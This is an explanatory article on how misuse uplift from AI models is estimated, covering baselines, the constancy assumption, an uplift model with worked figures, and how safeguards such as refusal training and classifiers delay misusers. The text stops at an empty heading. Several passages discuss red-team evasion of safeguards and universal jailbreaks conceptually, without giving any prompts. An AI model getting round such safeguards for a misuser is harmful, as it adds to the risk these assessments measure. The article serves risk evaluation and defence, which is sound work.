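# External factors held constant in estimates of AI misuse uplift

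## Misuse uplift and the conditions around a model

Misuse uplift is the extra risk of deliberate harm from making an AI model available, compared with a world in which it is not available. AI developers and government institutes estimate it when deciding whether a model can be released to the public, and with what protections. The estimate depends on the conditions an analyst assumes the two worlds share, including what people can look up, what they can buy, which other AI systems they can use, and how well potential victims defend themselves. Most analysts hold these conditions constant across both worlds.

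Suppose a tester gets an accurate, alarming answer about a dangerous process from an AI assistant. If the first page of search results contains the same answer, the assistant would save a person with bad intentions only a few minutes. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize much safety testing for omitting this comparison. Red teams (people whom a developer asks to provoke harmful output) tend to stop once the output appears, and their reports rarely say how far a motivated person would have got with ordinary web search. Tests built on one-off questions can also understate the risk, because they would miss a model that gives no single shocking answer but helps someone through weeks of planning and troubleshooting.

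Causing harm also depends on tasks the model doesn't help with. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. For example, a person with perfect instructions but no equipment still can't carry them out.

### Two scenarios and a difference

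Misuse uplift is the risk in the action scenario minus the risk in the baseline scenario. In the baseline scenario, the model under assessment is not available. In the action scenario, the developer has deployed it with a stated set of safeguards. Risk in either scenario combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so one can express it as expected harm per year.

In an example with invented figures, misusers make 100 attempts a year to cause some harm, where an attempt is one sustained effort. Each success does 10 units of damage. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. With the safeguarded model, 2% succeed, so the expected harm is 20 units a year. The misuse uplift is the difference, 10 units a year.

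Misuse uplift is one kind of marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk in a scenario, which is 20 units in the action scenario above. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the focus on marginal risk generally sensible, and there is no obvious alternative for judging a single model. But the estimate depends heavily on the baseline, which can exclude modern AI altogether or include the rival models already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* observes that developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use.

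Whether a model passes a risk limit can depend on whether the limit applies to uplift or to absolute risk. In the invented example, the model passes a limit of 15 units if the limit is on uplift (10) but fails if it is on absolute risk (20). The wording of real documents can leave unclear which is meant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) states its main claim in one place as the assistant not *posing* risk above a threshold and in another as it not *increasing* risk above that threshold. The paper's calculation subtracts the baseline, so the limit presumably applies to the difference, but a reader who saw only the first wording could easily take it for a limit on the total.

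"Uplift" has a second sense in the literature. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the performance of people working with the AI to that of people working without it. In the invented example the chance of success doubles, so the ratio of success rates would be 2. It would also be 2 if the chance rose from one in a million to two in a million, though the expected harm would barely change. If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability and a reason for the closest scrutiny. This ratio describes how much the model helps someone who is already trying. Calculating the difference in risk also requires their initial chance of success, the number of people who try, and the damage a success does.

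### What safeguards avert is a separate question

A safeguard is a developer's measure against misuse of its own model. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a fairly typical set: training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans with reports to the police in bad cases, cash rewards for reporting ways past the protections, and daily patches. Nobody expects these safeguards to be impenetrable. In their model, safeguards work by taking up a misuser's time (the "evasion cost"), and someone who has to spend long enough looking for holes may give up or run out of time for the rest of the attempt.

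Measuring the effect of safeguards requires a third scenario, in which the developer deploys the same model without them. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed in this scenario, which is also an invented figure. The expected harm is then 50 units a year.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Attempts that succeed | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model not available | 1% | 10 units |
| Model deployed with safeguards | 2% | 20 units |
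| Model deployed without safeguards | 5% | 50 units |

The safeguarded model adds 10 units of risk (20 minus 10) compared with a world without it, and the safeguards avert 30 units (50 minus 20). Together these make 40 units, the risk the model would have added without safeguards.

Tests of safeguards provide evidence about the 30 units a year that the safeguards avert, which is easily confused with the 10 units of uplift that people want to know about. If a developer reports that its filters stopped nearly every harmful request in testing, it has shown that the filters are effective, but whether the deployed model still adds risk depends on what gets through and on what misusers could have managed without the model. With a much stronger model, half of all attempts might succeed without safeguards and 5% with them. The safeguards would then avert 450 units a year, fifteen times as much as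 before, but uplift would also quadruple, to 40 units. At the other extreme, a weak model may provide no uplift even if it has no safeguards to avert harm. An argument for deploying a model because it is too weak to add risk is an "inability" safety case, which Clymer and colleagues set aside at the outset because they assume a model that is dangerous without protection.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that older risk management distinguishes inherent risk, the level before mitigations, from residual risk, the level after them. In the example these are 50 and 20, and the difference is the risk averted. Both figures still include the baseline, so saying that "residual risk is low" doesn't yet describe uplift.

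### What lies outside the model

An external factor is anything outside the model and its safeguards that affects the risk. The main kinds, with a plain example of each:

- Public information: a textbook in any university library explains part of the task.
- Tools and materials: a necessary instrument costs more than a lone person can pay.
- Other AI systems: someone whom one assistant refuses can try another company's, or download an open-weight model, whose developer cannot withdraw it once people hold copies of its parameters.
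- Defences: a hospital keeps offline copies of its records, so an attack on its computers costs it a day and not a month.
- Legal controls: a law obliges suppliers to check who is buying a dangerous material.
- The number and persistence of misusers: few people try in a given year, and most of those give up within a fortnight.

NIST names most of these factors in its advice on risk assessment. It tells developers to account for the tools and models that misusers already have, limits on access to physical resources, society's preparedness, and how many malicious actors there may be and how willing they are. It adds that existing controls on physical materials may affect real-world risk substantially more than the model does.

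Safeguards are sometimes hard to separate from external factors. When a developer reports a user to the police, the report is part of its safeguards, but the developer does not control what the police do with it. An estimate that credits the safeguard with deterring people therefore depends partly on how the police respond.

It isn't obvious that the last item on the list, the number of attempts, is external to the model. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year. They treat persistence as a distribution of the time different people are willing to invest, and they count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead splits risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack, and lets AI affect all four. In seven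 of its nine attack scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the total estimated risk above the baseline, and no single quantity accounted for most of the rise. These estimates come from models rather than counts of attacks, and the paper presents them as tentative. Still, an analyst who fixes the number of attempts will leave out anyone who tries only because an assistant tempted them to.

### The constancy assumption

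The constancy assumption is that external factors take the same values in the baseline and action scenarios. Clymer and colleagues build it into their equations by using the same symbols, with and without the assistant, for the expected number of attempts, the damage per success and the distribution of time that misusers invest. Only the chance of succeeding in a given time differs. They acknowledge that their model rests on assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative".

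Analysts hold external factors constant when estimating misuse uplift, even though that assumption may be false, because otherwise they would attribute the effects of other changes in the world to the model. Suppose an outside tool becomes cheaper in the year a model is released, and this raises everyone's chance of success by one percentage point, whether or not they have the model. In the year before release, 1% of attempts succeeded and the expected harm was 10 units. In the year after, 3% succeed and the expected harm is 30 units. Comparing the two years would give an uplift of 20 units, but the cheaper tool accounts for half of that. If both scenarios include the tool's new price, the chance of success is 2% without the model and 3% with it. The expected harm is then 20 units without the model and 30 with it, so the model adds 10 units.

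The error can also make a model look less harmful than it is. If hospitals, for example, adopt a defence in the year of release that halves the damage from each success, the expected harm with the model is 10 units. That is the same as the year before without it, so the model would seem to have added no harm.

"Constant" therefore means the same in both scenarios, though the factors can change over time. The tool may get cheaper every month, as long as it does so in both scenarios. NIST accordingly advises developers to update their estimates when changes in the wider ecosystem make society more or less vulnerable.

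Analysts also have a more practical reason to hold external factors constant. Once a model is released, they can't observe the world without it, so they have to estimate that world from expert judgement, evidence from before the release, or trials in which some participants work without the model. Holding external factors constant at least gives them a definite scenario to estimate. The assumption fails when the deployment itself changes one of these factors, for instance when defenders use the new model to repair systems that misusers would attack.

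### Who uses the estimates, and for what

Developers use such comparisons in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie a model's capabilities to the precautions it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks are especially valuable for risks where a model offers more than existing tools do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this comparison twice. A category of risk qualifies for close tracking only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the outcome using existing tools without frontier AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, uses the same test for its middle tier. Its lowest tier is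 for models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts.

These judgements determine when a model needs safeguards. Under the 2025 text, a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and called for stronger safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that risk assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed.

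Developers often decide how to release a model without estimating the size of the uplift, since they can act on being unable to rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testers can measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections, but deciding whether to deploy the model requires a risk threshold and a way to link those measurements to risk. Institute staff co-wrote the paper by Clymer and colleagues to supply one such link in the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The paper's hypothetical developer deploys a model only if the estimated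 risk is below the threshold. It then keeps testing, and if the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, it has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The paper describes the one-month figure as arbitrary and the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also warns that a safety case may need revision because parts of the route to harm that don't involve AI have become easier, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

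## Calculating uplift for a model with safeguards

Clymer and colleagues use four equations, which they call an uplift model, to convert safeguard test results into an estimate of harm per year. They call the AI model under assessment "the assistant", which distinguishes it from the uplift model.

The equations use the same three scenarios as before: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards that answers every request ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and the assistant with its safeguards ("post"). A developer would not want to release a dangerous assistant without safeguards, but can test that version internally to learn how much help it could give. The developer then works out how much the safeguards delay that help.

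The calculation covers novices following one route to harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than 30,000 US dollars to spend. The safety case covers everyone else and every other route with a separate claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the limit in any other way. If that claim is wrong, the uplift model will leave out the extra risk, even if the developer fills it in carefully.

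### Risk in each scenario

The risk in any scenario is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, and $D$ is the expected damage from each success. People differ in how long they will persist, and $f_T(t)$ describes how common each length of attempt is. $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the misuser puts in time $t$. The integral averages that chance over attempts of all lengths, so the risk is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the damage.

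Each scenario has its own success curve, $p_{none}$, $p_{pre}$ or $p_{post}$. In this notation, misuse uplift is

$$U = R_{post} - R_{none}$$

Since $a$, $D$ and $f_T$ are the same in both terms, the subtraction simplifies to

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{post}(t) - p_{none}(t)\right] f_T(t)\,dt$$

The paper doesn't write out this last form, but it follows directly. This step already relies on the constancy assumption, because it would fail if the number of attempts, the damage or people's persistence differed between the scenarios.

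The paper's formula for $R_{none}$ uses $p_{pre}$, the curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint because the definitions require $p_{none}$. As written, the formula sets the baseline risk equal to the risk with the unprotected assistant, so any safeguard that worked at all would produce a negative uplift. No equation would use $p_{none}$, even though the paper asks experts to estimate it. The paper also describes the developer's first step as estimating the risk "assuming a scenario where the AI assistant is not deployed", which leaves little doubt that $p_{none}$ was intended.

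### How safeguards enter

Clymer and colleagues derive $p_{post}$ from $p_{pre}$ by adding the time that evasion takes. Suppose a misuser with the unprotected assistant makes $Q$ harmful requests a month, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ months. With safeguards, the same requests take longer by the evasion cost $E(r)$, the total time the misuser spends getting past safeguards to have $r$ requests answered. The last equation is

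$$p_{post}\left(r/Q + E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(r/Q\right)$$

With safeguards, the misuser reaches the same chance of success, but later. If 60 requests take three months without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another three, the chance of success after six months with safeguards equals the chance after three months without them.

To estimate $E(r)$, the developer has experts write a set of requests that represents the route to harm, and a red team tries to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). The developer uses the results to plot requests fulfilled against time spent for each team member, then combines and extrapolates these curves. The developer tests account bans separately, because a team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time on the other safeguards. In the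 main test, members keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds time to their total. A second team measures how much time to add.

Several of these choices lower the estimated effort needed to evade the safeguards, which raises the estimated risk. The paper calls for red teamers who are more skilled than novices, and it lets them make the requests in whatever order is easiest. A real misuser would mostly need the answers in a particular order.

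### A worked example

The following example, again with invented figures, gives success rates for attempts of different lengths. Misusers make 10 attempts a year, and each success does 1,000 units of damage. Evading the safeguards doubles the time needed to make the same progress.

| Length of attempt (invented figures) | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, assistant without safeguards | Success, assistant with safeguards |
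|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected harm per year | | 14 units | 90 units | 37 units |

The success rates with safeguards come from halving the time. Twelve months with safeguards count as six without them, which gives a 2.0% chance of success, and six months count as three, which gives 1.0%. Three months count as one and a half, and interpolating linearly between the one-month and three-month rates without safeguards gives 0.4%. One month counts as about two weeks, and the chance is zero because the paper assumes that nobody succeeds in less than a month.

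Without the assistant, the average chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 1.0%, or 0.14%. Ten attempts a year at 0.14%, with 1,000 units of damage per success, give an expected 14 units of damage a year. The same calculation gives 90 units for the unprotected assistant and 37 for the safeguarded one. The misuse uplift is therefore 23 units (37 minus 14), and the safeguards avert 53 (90 minus 37).

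The 53 units averted do not depend on $p_{none}$. If experts had put the risk without the assistant at 5 units instead of 14, the uplift would be 32, and the safeguards would still avert 53. A developer can therefore estimate how much risk its safeguards avert without knowing what people could manage on their own, but it needs to know that to estimate uplift. Both estimates require $a$, $D$ and $f_T$, which scale the results.

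Doubling the time is a convenient simplification because it assumes that every request takes the same extra effort. In practice, most of the effort of evading safeguards may come at the start. The paper considers a "universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that works for any request. Finding one would take a lot of effort, but using it afterwards would take little. If everyone in the example spent one month evading the safeguards at the start and no extra time later, the risk with safeguards would be about 61 units and the uplift 47.

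The UK's AI Security Institute has measured this kind of effort. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still short compared with an attempt, which by definition lasts more than two weeks. Novices would presumably need longer than experts, and bans or daily patches might force them to repeat the work, so the measured time can't simply be used as $E(r)$.

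The effort needed to evade safeguards also varies, so the paper treats $E(r)$ as a random variable. Using only the average could understate the risk. Suppose half the misusers in the example get past the safeguards with no delay and the other half need three times as long, so that evasion still doubles the time on average. The risk would be 90 units if no one were delayed and about 22 if everyone needed three times as long. With half the misusers in each group, it is 56 units, compared with 37 when calculated from the average. The misusers who face no delay account for 45 of the 56 units.

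### Where external factors sit

External factors affect the uplift model's result through its inputs, most of which come from expert judgement. The model has no separate term for these factors.

| Input | Evidence for it | External factors it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, attempts per year | Expert judgement | How many people want to cause the harm; deterrence by law |
| $D$, damage per success | Expert judgement | Defences and emergency response |
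| $f_T$, time invested | Expert judgement | Persistence |
| $p_{none}$, success without the assistant | Expert judgement | Public information, tools, materials, other AI systems |
| $p_{pre}$ and $Q$, success and request rate with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement and capability tests | The same factors, in combination with the assistant |
| $E(r)$, evasion cost | Safeguard tests | Publicly known ways past safeguards; outside help that a misuser can afford |

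Clymer and colleagues note that measures that make society more robust, such as hardening critical infrastructure, do not change the evasion cost. These measures lower either $D$ or the chance of success, with or without the assistant.

The calculation automatically holds $a$, $D$ and $f_T$ constant, but the analyst has to hold information and tools constant. A misuser with the assistant still uses the library and still has to buy equipment, so a fall in the price of a tool should normally raise both $p_{none}$ and $p_{pre}$, but the equations don't guarantee this. If experts estimated $p_{none}$ from last year's case studies and the developer estimated $p_{pre}$ from this year's tests, the calculation would wrongly attribute a year of outside progress in information and tools to the assistant.

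How hard the safeguards are to evade also depends on the outside world. The red team may use whatever misusers could use, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, so a test done in January reflects the ways past the safeguards that people could find or buy then. This is one reason the developer in the paper keeps testing after release.

### The six assumptions

The paper lists six assumptions, and constancy is not among them by name:

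1. Novices can cause the harm only by spending at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time the harm requires.
5. Misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and simply spend more time on evasion.
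6. Misusers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more.

The assumption about time (number 4) comes closest to assuming that external factors stay constant. Under number 4, the assistant affects risk only through the time required, so it can't lead more people to try, make a success more damaging, keep people trying for longer or help defenders limit the damage. But number 4 can hold even when an external factor changes. For example, if the assistant's release led suppliers to make a necessary tool cheaper, the harm would take less time, which is the only effect number 4 allows.

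Number 2 holds the number of attempts constant from year to year. That alone would allow 10 attempts a year without the assistant and 15 with it, but both formulas use the same $a$, so the number must also be the same with and without the assistant.

Independence (number 3) is less restrictive than it sounds, since clustering of successes doesn't by itself change their expected total. A problem arises when one attempt affects the prospects of another. A publicized success might inspire imitators, or lead a government to restrict a material so that later attempts fail. Such responses would presumably be more common in the scenario with more successes, and the external factors would then differ between the scenarios.

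The model counts only people who persist for more than two weeks (number 1), and the number of relevant attempts may not stay constant if the assistant is very capable. If the assistant let somebody succeed in three days, efforts that were previously too short to count would become dangerous, which would in effect increase that number.

The assumptions about requests (5 and 6) describe how misusers deal with safeguards, and bear less directly on whether external factors stay constant. For assumption 6, the paper recommends choosing a high number of requests per day to be conservative. This makes the estimate more cautious in tests of patching, because the red team gets more answers out of each weakness before the developer repairs it. But in the equation for $p_{post}$, it seems to make the estimate less cautious. If misusers make half as many requests as the analyst assumes, only half as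 many requests have to get past the safeguards, so the analyst has overstated how much the safeguards slow misusers down.

It is also harder to be conservative about a difference than about a total. A cautious estimate of uplift needs a high $p_{post}$ and a low $p_{none}$. An expert who assumes that novices could do a lot without AI, perhaps to err on the side of safety, will lower the estimated uplift.

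### Falling back on the route without the assistant

Assuming that misusers never change their plans (number 5) can produce an oddly negative uplift when safeguards are strong. Suppose evasion multiplies the time needed by six instead of two. Twelve months with safeguards are then equivalent to two months without them, which gives a 0.6% chance of success, and six months are equivalent to one, which gives 0.2%. Shorter attempts never succeed. The risk is 6 units a year with the safeguarded assistant and 14 without the assistant, so the uplift is minus 8 units. This would imply that releasing the assistant protects people by wasting misusers' time.

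A misuser in this position could ignore the assistant and proceed as they would have without it. Their chance of success with the assistant available should therefore not drop below $p_{none}$ for an attempt of the same length. If the analyst uses the larger of $p_{post}$ and $p_{none}$, the risk becomes 14 units and the uplift becomes zero. The base case does not change, because $p_{post}$ is already at least as high as $p_{none}$ for every length of attempt.

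Clymer and colleagues don't include this minimum in their equations, but they come close to the idea. They say experts might easily judge that evading the safeguards takes more time than the assistant's answers save. In that case a misuser has no reason to use the assistant, which suggests an uplift of zero rather than a negative one.

With the minimum in place, the safeguards avert 76 units (90 minus 14), rather than the 84 given by the original equation. The averted risk now depends on $p_{none}$, because safeguards can't avert more risk than the assistant would have added without them. It is independent of the baseline only while a misuser still gains from using the safeguarded assistant.

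Analysts of terrorism have argued that models should account for attackers changing their plans. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) contrast natural and engineering hazards with adversaries, who can observe weaknesses and adapt to them. In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) report that a US National Research Council committee faulted a 2006 government assessment partly for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models an attacker who sees the defender's controls and then picks the attack with the highest expected utility. If the attacker's options include working without the assistant, the minimum follows from that choice.

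*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a weaker version in its prompt for estimating success rates with a language model. The estimator is to consider the baseline success rate when setting the lowest plausible value.

The fallback argument assumes that misusers know when to give up on the assistant. Someone with twelve months might waste six of them trying to get past the safeguards before turning to other methods, which would reduce their chance of success from 1.0% to 0.4%. Strong safeguards could therefore cause a small negative uplift, although a developer would be unwise to count on it.

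Misusers can also combine the two routes, using the assistant where its safeguards are easy to get past and doing everything else without it. This could work better than either route alone, so analysts should treat the larger of the two routes' chances of success as a minimum estimate.

### Models that let more factors change

The uplift model is simple partly because it holds $a$ and $D$ constant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which lets AI change the number of actors, their attempts, their success and the damage, gives some idea of how hard it is to let them vary. In that study, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one attack scenario, discussed them and then revised them. Their estimates of how AI would change the number of actors, attempts and damage varied much more than their estimates of how it would change probabilities. By fixing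 $a$ and $D$, Clymer and colleagues leave out the effects on which experts seem to disagree most. Their estimate looks more precise partly because of this omission.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the difference in expected harm along one attack pathway so that every factor has two values:

$$\Delta H = N_{AI}P_{AI}h_{AI} - N_0P_0h_0$$

$N$ is the number of attacks, $P$ is the chance that one succeeds and $h$ is the harm per success. The subscript 0 marks the baseline. In their main cyber calculations, AI increases the number of attacks and, on three of the pathways, the chance of success. The harm per success stays fixed, although the equation allows it to change. They describe their parameter values as illustrative, so the equation's structure is more useful than the results.

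They treat access conditions much more crudely than an evasion curve does. They multiply harm by a single number, which is 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for an open-weight model. If the number multiplies all the harm in the AI scenario, as their general equation suggests, the fallback problem returns, because tight enough restrictions would bring the total below the baseline. Their more detailed cyber equation avoids this by applying the number only to the additional attacks that AI makes possible.

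Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a position between these two. The main comparison uses the same values in both scenarios for the number of people with each level of training, the share the authorities would stop, the chance that an attack spreads and the damage if it does. In the scenario with AI, a larger share of people have the necessary ability, and the share who would try doubles, except among the most specialized group, where it stays the same. Righetti therefore holds defences constant but not motivation, whereas Clymer and colleagues hold both constant.

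A study that asks experts for the total risk in each scenario must still specify what else changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' forecasts of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

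These figures resemble the none, pre and post scenarios, but the last forecast adds a legal control as well as safeguards. The three medians aren't enough to separate their effects, so the reduction of 0.85 percentage points can't be attributed to safeguards alone. The 0.3% is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028. It includes the effect of whatever AI they already expected to exist by then, so it is not quite a baseline in the sense of $R_{none}$.

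### Safeguard-conditioned uplift

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026) proposes a measure of "uplift" based on a different comparison. Mahato tests AI assistants for biology, some of them behind an added filter that can warn, redact or refuse. The analyst first declares a reference access condition, such as the assistant's draft answers before they reach the filter. Safeguard-conditioned uplift is the change in four scores when the same assistant runs under a different condition.

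Mahato keeps four scores separate because they measure different things, and a good safeguard should raise some and lower others. Two are accuracy on ordinary biology questions and on questions about hazardous knowledge. Another is the share of legitimate questions on which the safeguards intervene. The last is selectivity, meaning how much more often the safeguards intervene on risky requests than on matched harmless ones.

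Mahato's measure compares two ways of accessing the same assistant and doesn't consider a world without it. That makes it closer in structure to the 53 units that safeguards avert in the worked example than to the 23 units of misuse uplift. But it doesn't measure averted risk. The scores come from benchmark questions, and Mahato makes no claim about human capability or biological risk. The measure doesn't account for the number of attempts, the damage or the time people invest, so two safeguards with identical scores could avert very different amounts of harm.

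The experiments show why the reference condition must be chosen carefully. Two of six combinations of assistant and filter passed the paper's main test, with selectivity of 51 and 55 percentage points. Both used the same version of Claude Opus, which already refused many risky requests before they reached the filter. Those refusals alone produced 55 points of selectivity. One filter added nothing, and the other reduced selectivity by about 4 points. On 104 new pairs of requests, both combinations still distinguished risky requests from harmless ones, but they intervened on 40% and 30% of the harmless requests, above the paper's 20% limit.

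A developer could make a similar mistake with the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, who define the unprotected assistant as one that answers every request. If the developer estimated $p_{pre}$ from a version that still refused some requests, it would count those refusals twice, in $p_{pre}$ and in the estimated effort required to evade the safeguards. Its estimates of $p_{post}$ and uplift would then be too low.

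## What holding a factor constant does to the estimate

The 23 units of uplift in the worked example depend on 10 attempts a year, 1,000 units of damage per success, and the tools, laws and public information that affect the success rates. All of these are the same with and without the assistant, but most of them don't cancel out in the subtraction, so their values still affect the estimate. Analysts also mean different things when they call a factor constant.

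### Three meanings of "constant"

The constancy assumption requires a factor to be equal in both scenarios. An analyst can also hold a factor constant by freezing it at a past date, or by assuming that it stays steady over the period of the forecast. An estimate can meet any one of these conditions and break the other two:

- Equal in both scenarios: a necessary tool gets cheaper every month of the coming year, and the analyst uses the same falling price with and without the assistant. The price isn't frozen at a past date, and it isn't steady.
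- Frozen at a past date: the analyst takes the baseline from the tools of 2021 but lets tools keep improving over the coming year in the action scenario. The tools then differ between the scenarios, and in one of them they change during the forecast.
- Steady over the forecast: on current evidence, the analyst expects 10 attempts a year without the assistant and 15 with it, spread evenly over the year. The number is steady, but it isn't equal in both scenarios and doesn't come from a past date.

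An estimate isolates the effect of the assistant only if external factors are the same in the scenarios with and without it. Suppose better tools have doubled every chance of success in the worked example since 2021, whether or not people have the assistant. With today's tools in both scenarios, the expected harm is 14 units a year without the assistant and 37 with it, so the uplift is 23. With 2021 tools in both, the figures are 7 and 18.5, so the uplift is 11.5. If the analyst instead subtracts the 2021 figure without the assistant (7) from today's figure with it (37), the result is 30, but 7 of those units come from better tools.

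OpenAI's April 2025 framework judges a model's help in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021. It allows this confusion because it doesn't specify which tools the novice uses alongside the model, so both the 11.5 and the 30 would fit its wording. OpenAI's threshold describes a capability rather than a number of units, but an evaluator would still have to choose between the two figures.

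Analysts can also hold a factor constant unintentionally. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates baseline risk, meaning the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. Those sources depend on the defences and tools in use when the incidents happened, so the baseline will reflect past conditions unless analysts adjust it.

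How long a factor must stay steady depends on how often the analyst repeats the estimate. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps testing and forecasts risk about a month ahead, so later estimates should reflect slow changes in external factors if the experts also revise their inputs. The factors must stay steady for longer in the paper's simulation of a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves time for the developer's one-month response. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the rate or spacing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak led more people to attempt misuse, the risk would pass the limit sooner.

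### Why a shared factor often doesn't cancel

A factor does not affect the uplift only if it changes the risk with and without an AI assistant by the same number of units. Suppose a separate group of misusers, who would never use the assistant, causes 10 units of harm a year. Including them raises the total from 14 to 24 units without the assistant and from 37 to 47 with it, so the uplift is still 23.

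Many factors multiply the risk instead. If a factor multiplies it by $k$ in both scenarios, the uplift becomes

$$kR_{post} - kR_{none} = kU$$

If a legal control on a necessary material halves every chance of success, the risk without the assistant falls from 14 units to 7 and the risk with it falls from 37 to 18.5, so the uplift falls from 23 to 11.5. The uplift halves even though the control is identical in both scenarios, as the constancy assumption requires. Real controls may affect the two scenarios unequally. In the equations of Clymer and colleagues, the number of attempts ($a$) and the damage per success ($D$) always scale both risks, and therefore the uplift, by the same proportion, because they stand outside the integral.

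Whether an outside factor adds or multiplies depends on how the steps of an attempt fit together. Anterola and colleagues model some cyberattacks as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each phase. Suppose the assistant raises the chance $m$ of completing one phase, while an outside factor sets the chance $s$ of completing another. For attempts of a given length, the uplift is

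$$U = aDs\,(m_{post} - m_{none})$$

so $s$ scales the uplift. If $s$ is zero because nobody can obtain the material, even a very capable assistant adds nothing.

For a phase in which either of two methods is enough, Anterola and colleagues use $1-(1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that each method works. If the assistant affects only $p$ and the outside factor affects only $q$, the gain from the assistant is

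$$(1-q)(p_{post} - p_{none})$$

When $q$ is 1%, the outside method barely affects the gain, because it adds nearly the same risk to both scenarios. When $q$ is 50%, it halves the gain, because half the people who would otherwise have needed the assistant succeed through the outside method.

Evidence about people working without AI can't show which case applies. In the earlier example, a cheaper tool raised success without the model from 1% to 2% and left the uplift at 10 units. If the tool had doubled the chance of success both with and without the model, success without the model would have shown the same rise, but success with it would have reached 4%, and the uplift 20 units. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs results from people using the model with and without the cheaper tool, or a good account of which steps the tool affects.

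Some factors are neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose misusers in the worked example give up sooner, so that 70% of attempts last one month, 20% three months, 8% six months and 2% twelve months. The expected harm falls to 7.2 units without the assistant and 20 with it, so the uplift falls to 12.8 units. The ratio between the two risks rises slightly, because the assistant quadruples the chance of success in a three-month attempt but only doubles it in a twelve-month one, and long attempts now make up less of the total.

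| Conditions in both scenarios (invented figures) | Risk, no assistant | Risk, assistant with safeguards | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 14 | 37 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Separate group adds 10 units | 24 | 47 | 23 | 2.0 |
| Control halves every chance of success | 7 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Misusers give up sooner | 7.2 | 20 | 12.8 | 2.8 |

### When the verdict changes but the model doesn't

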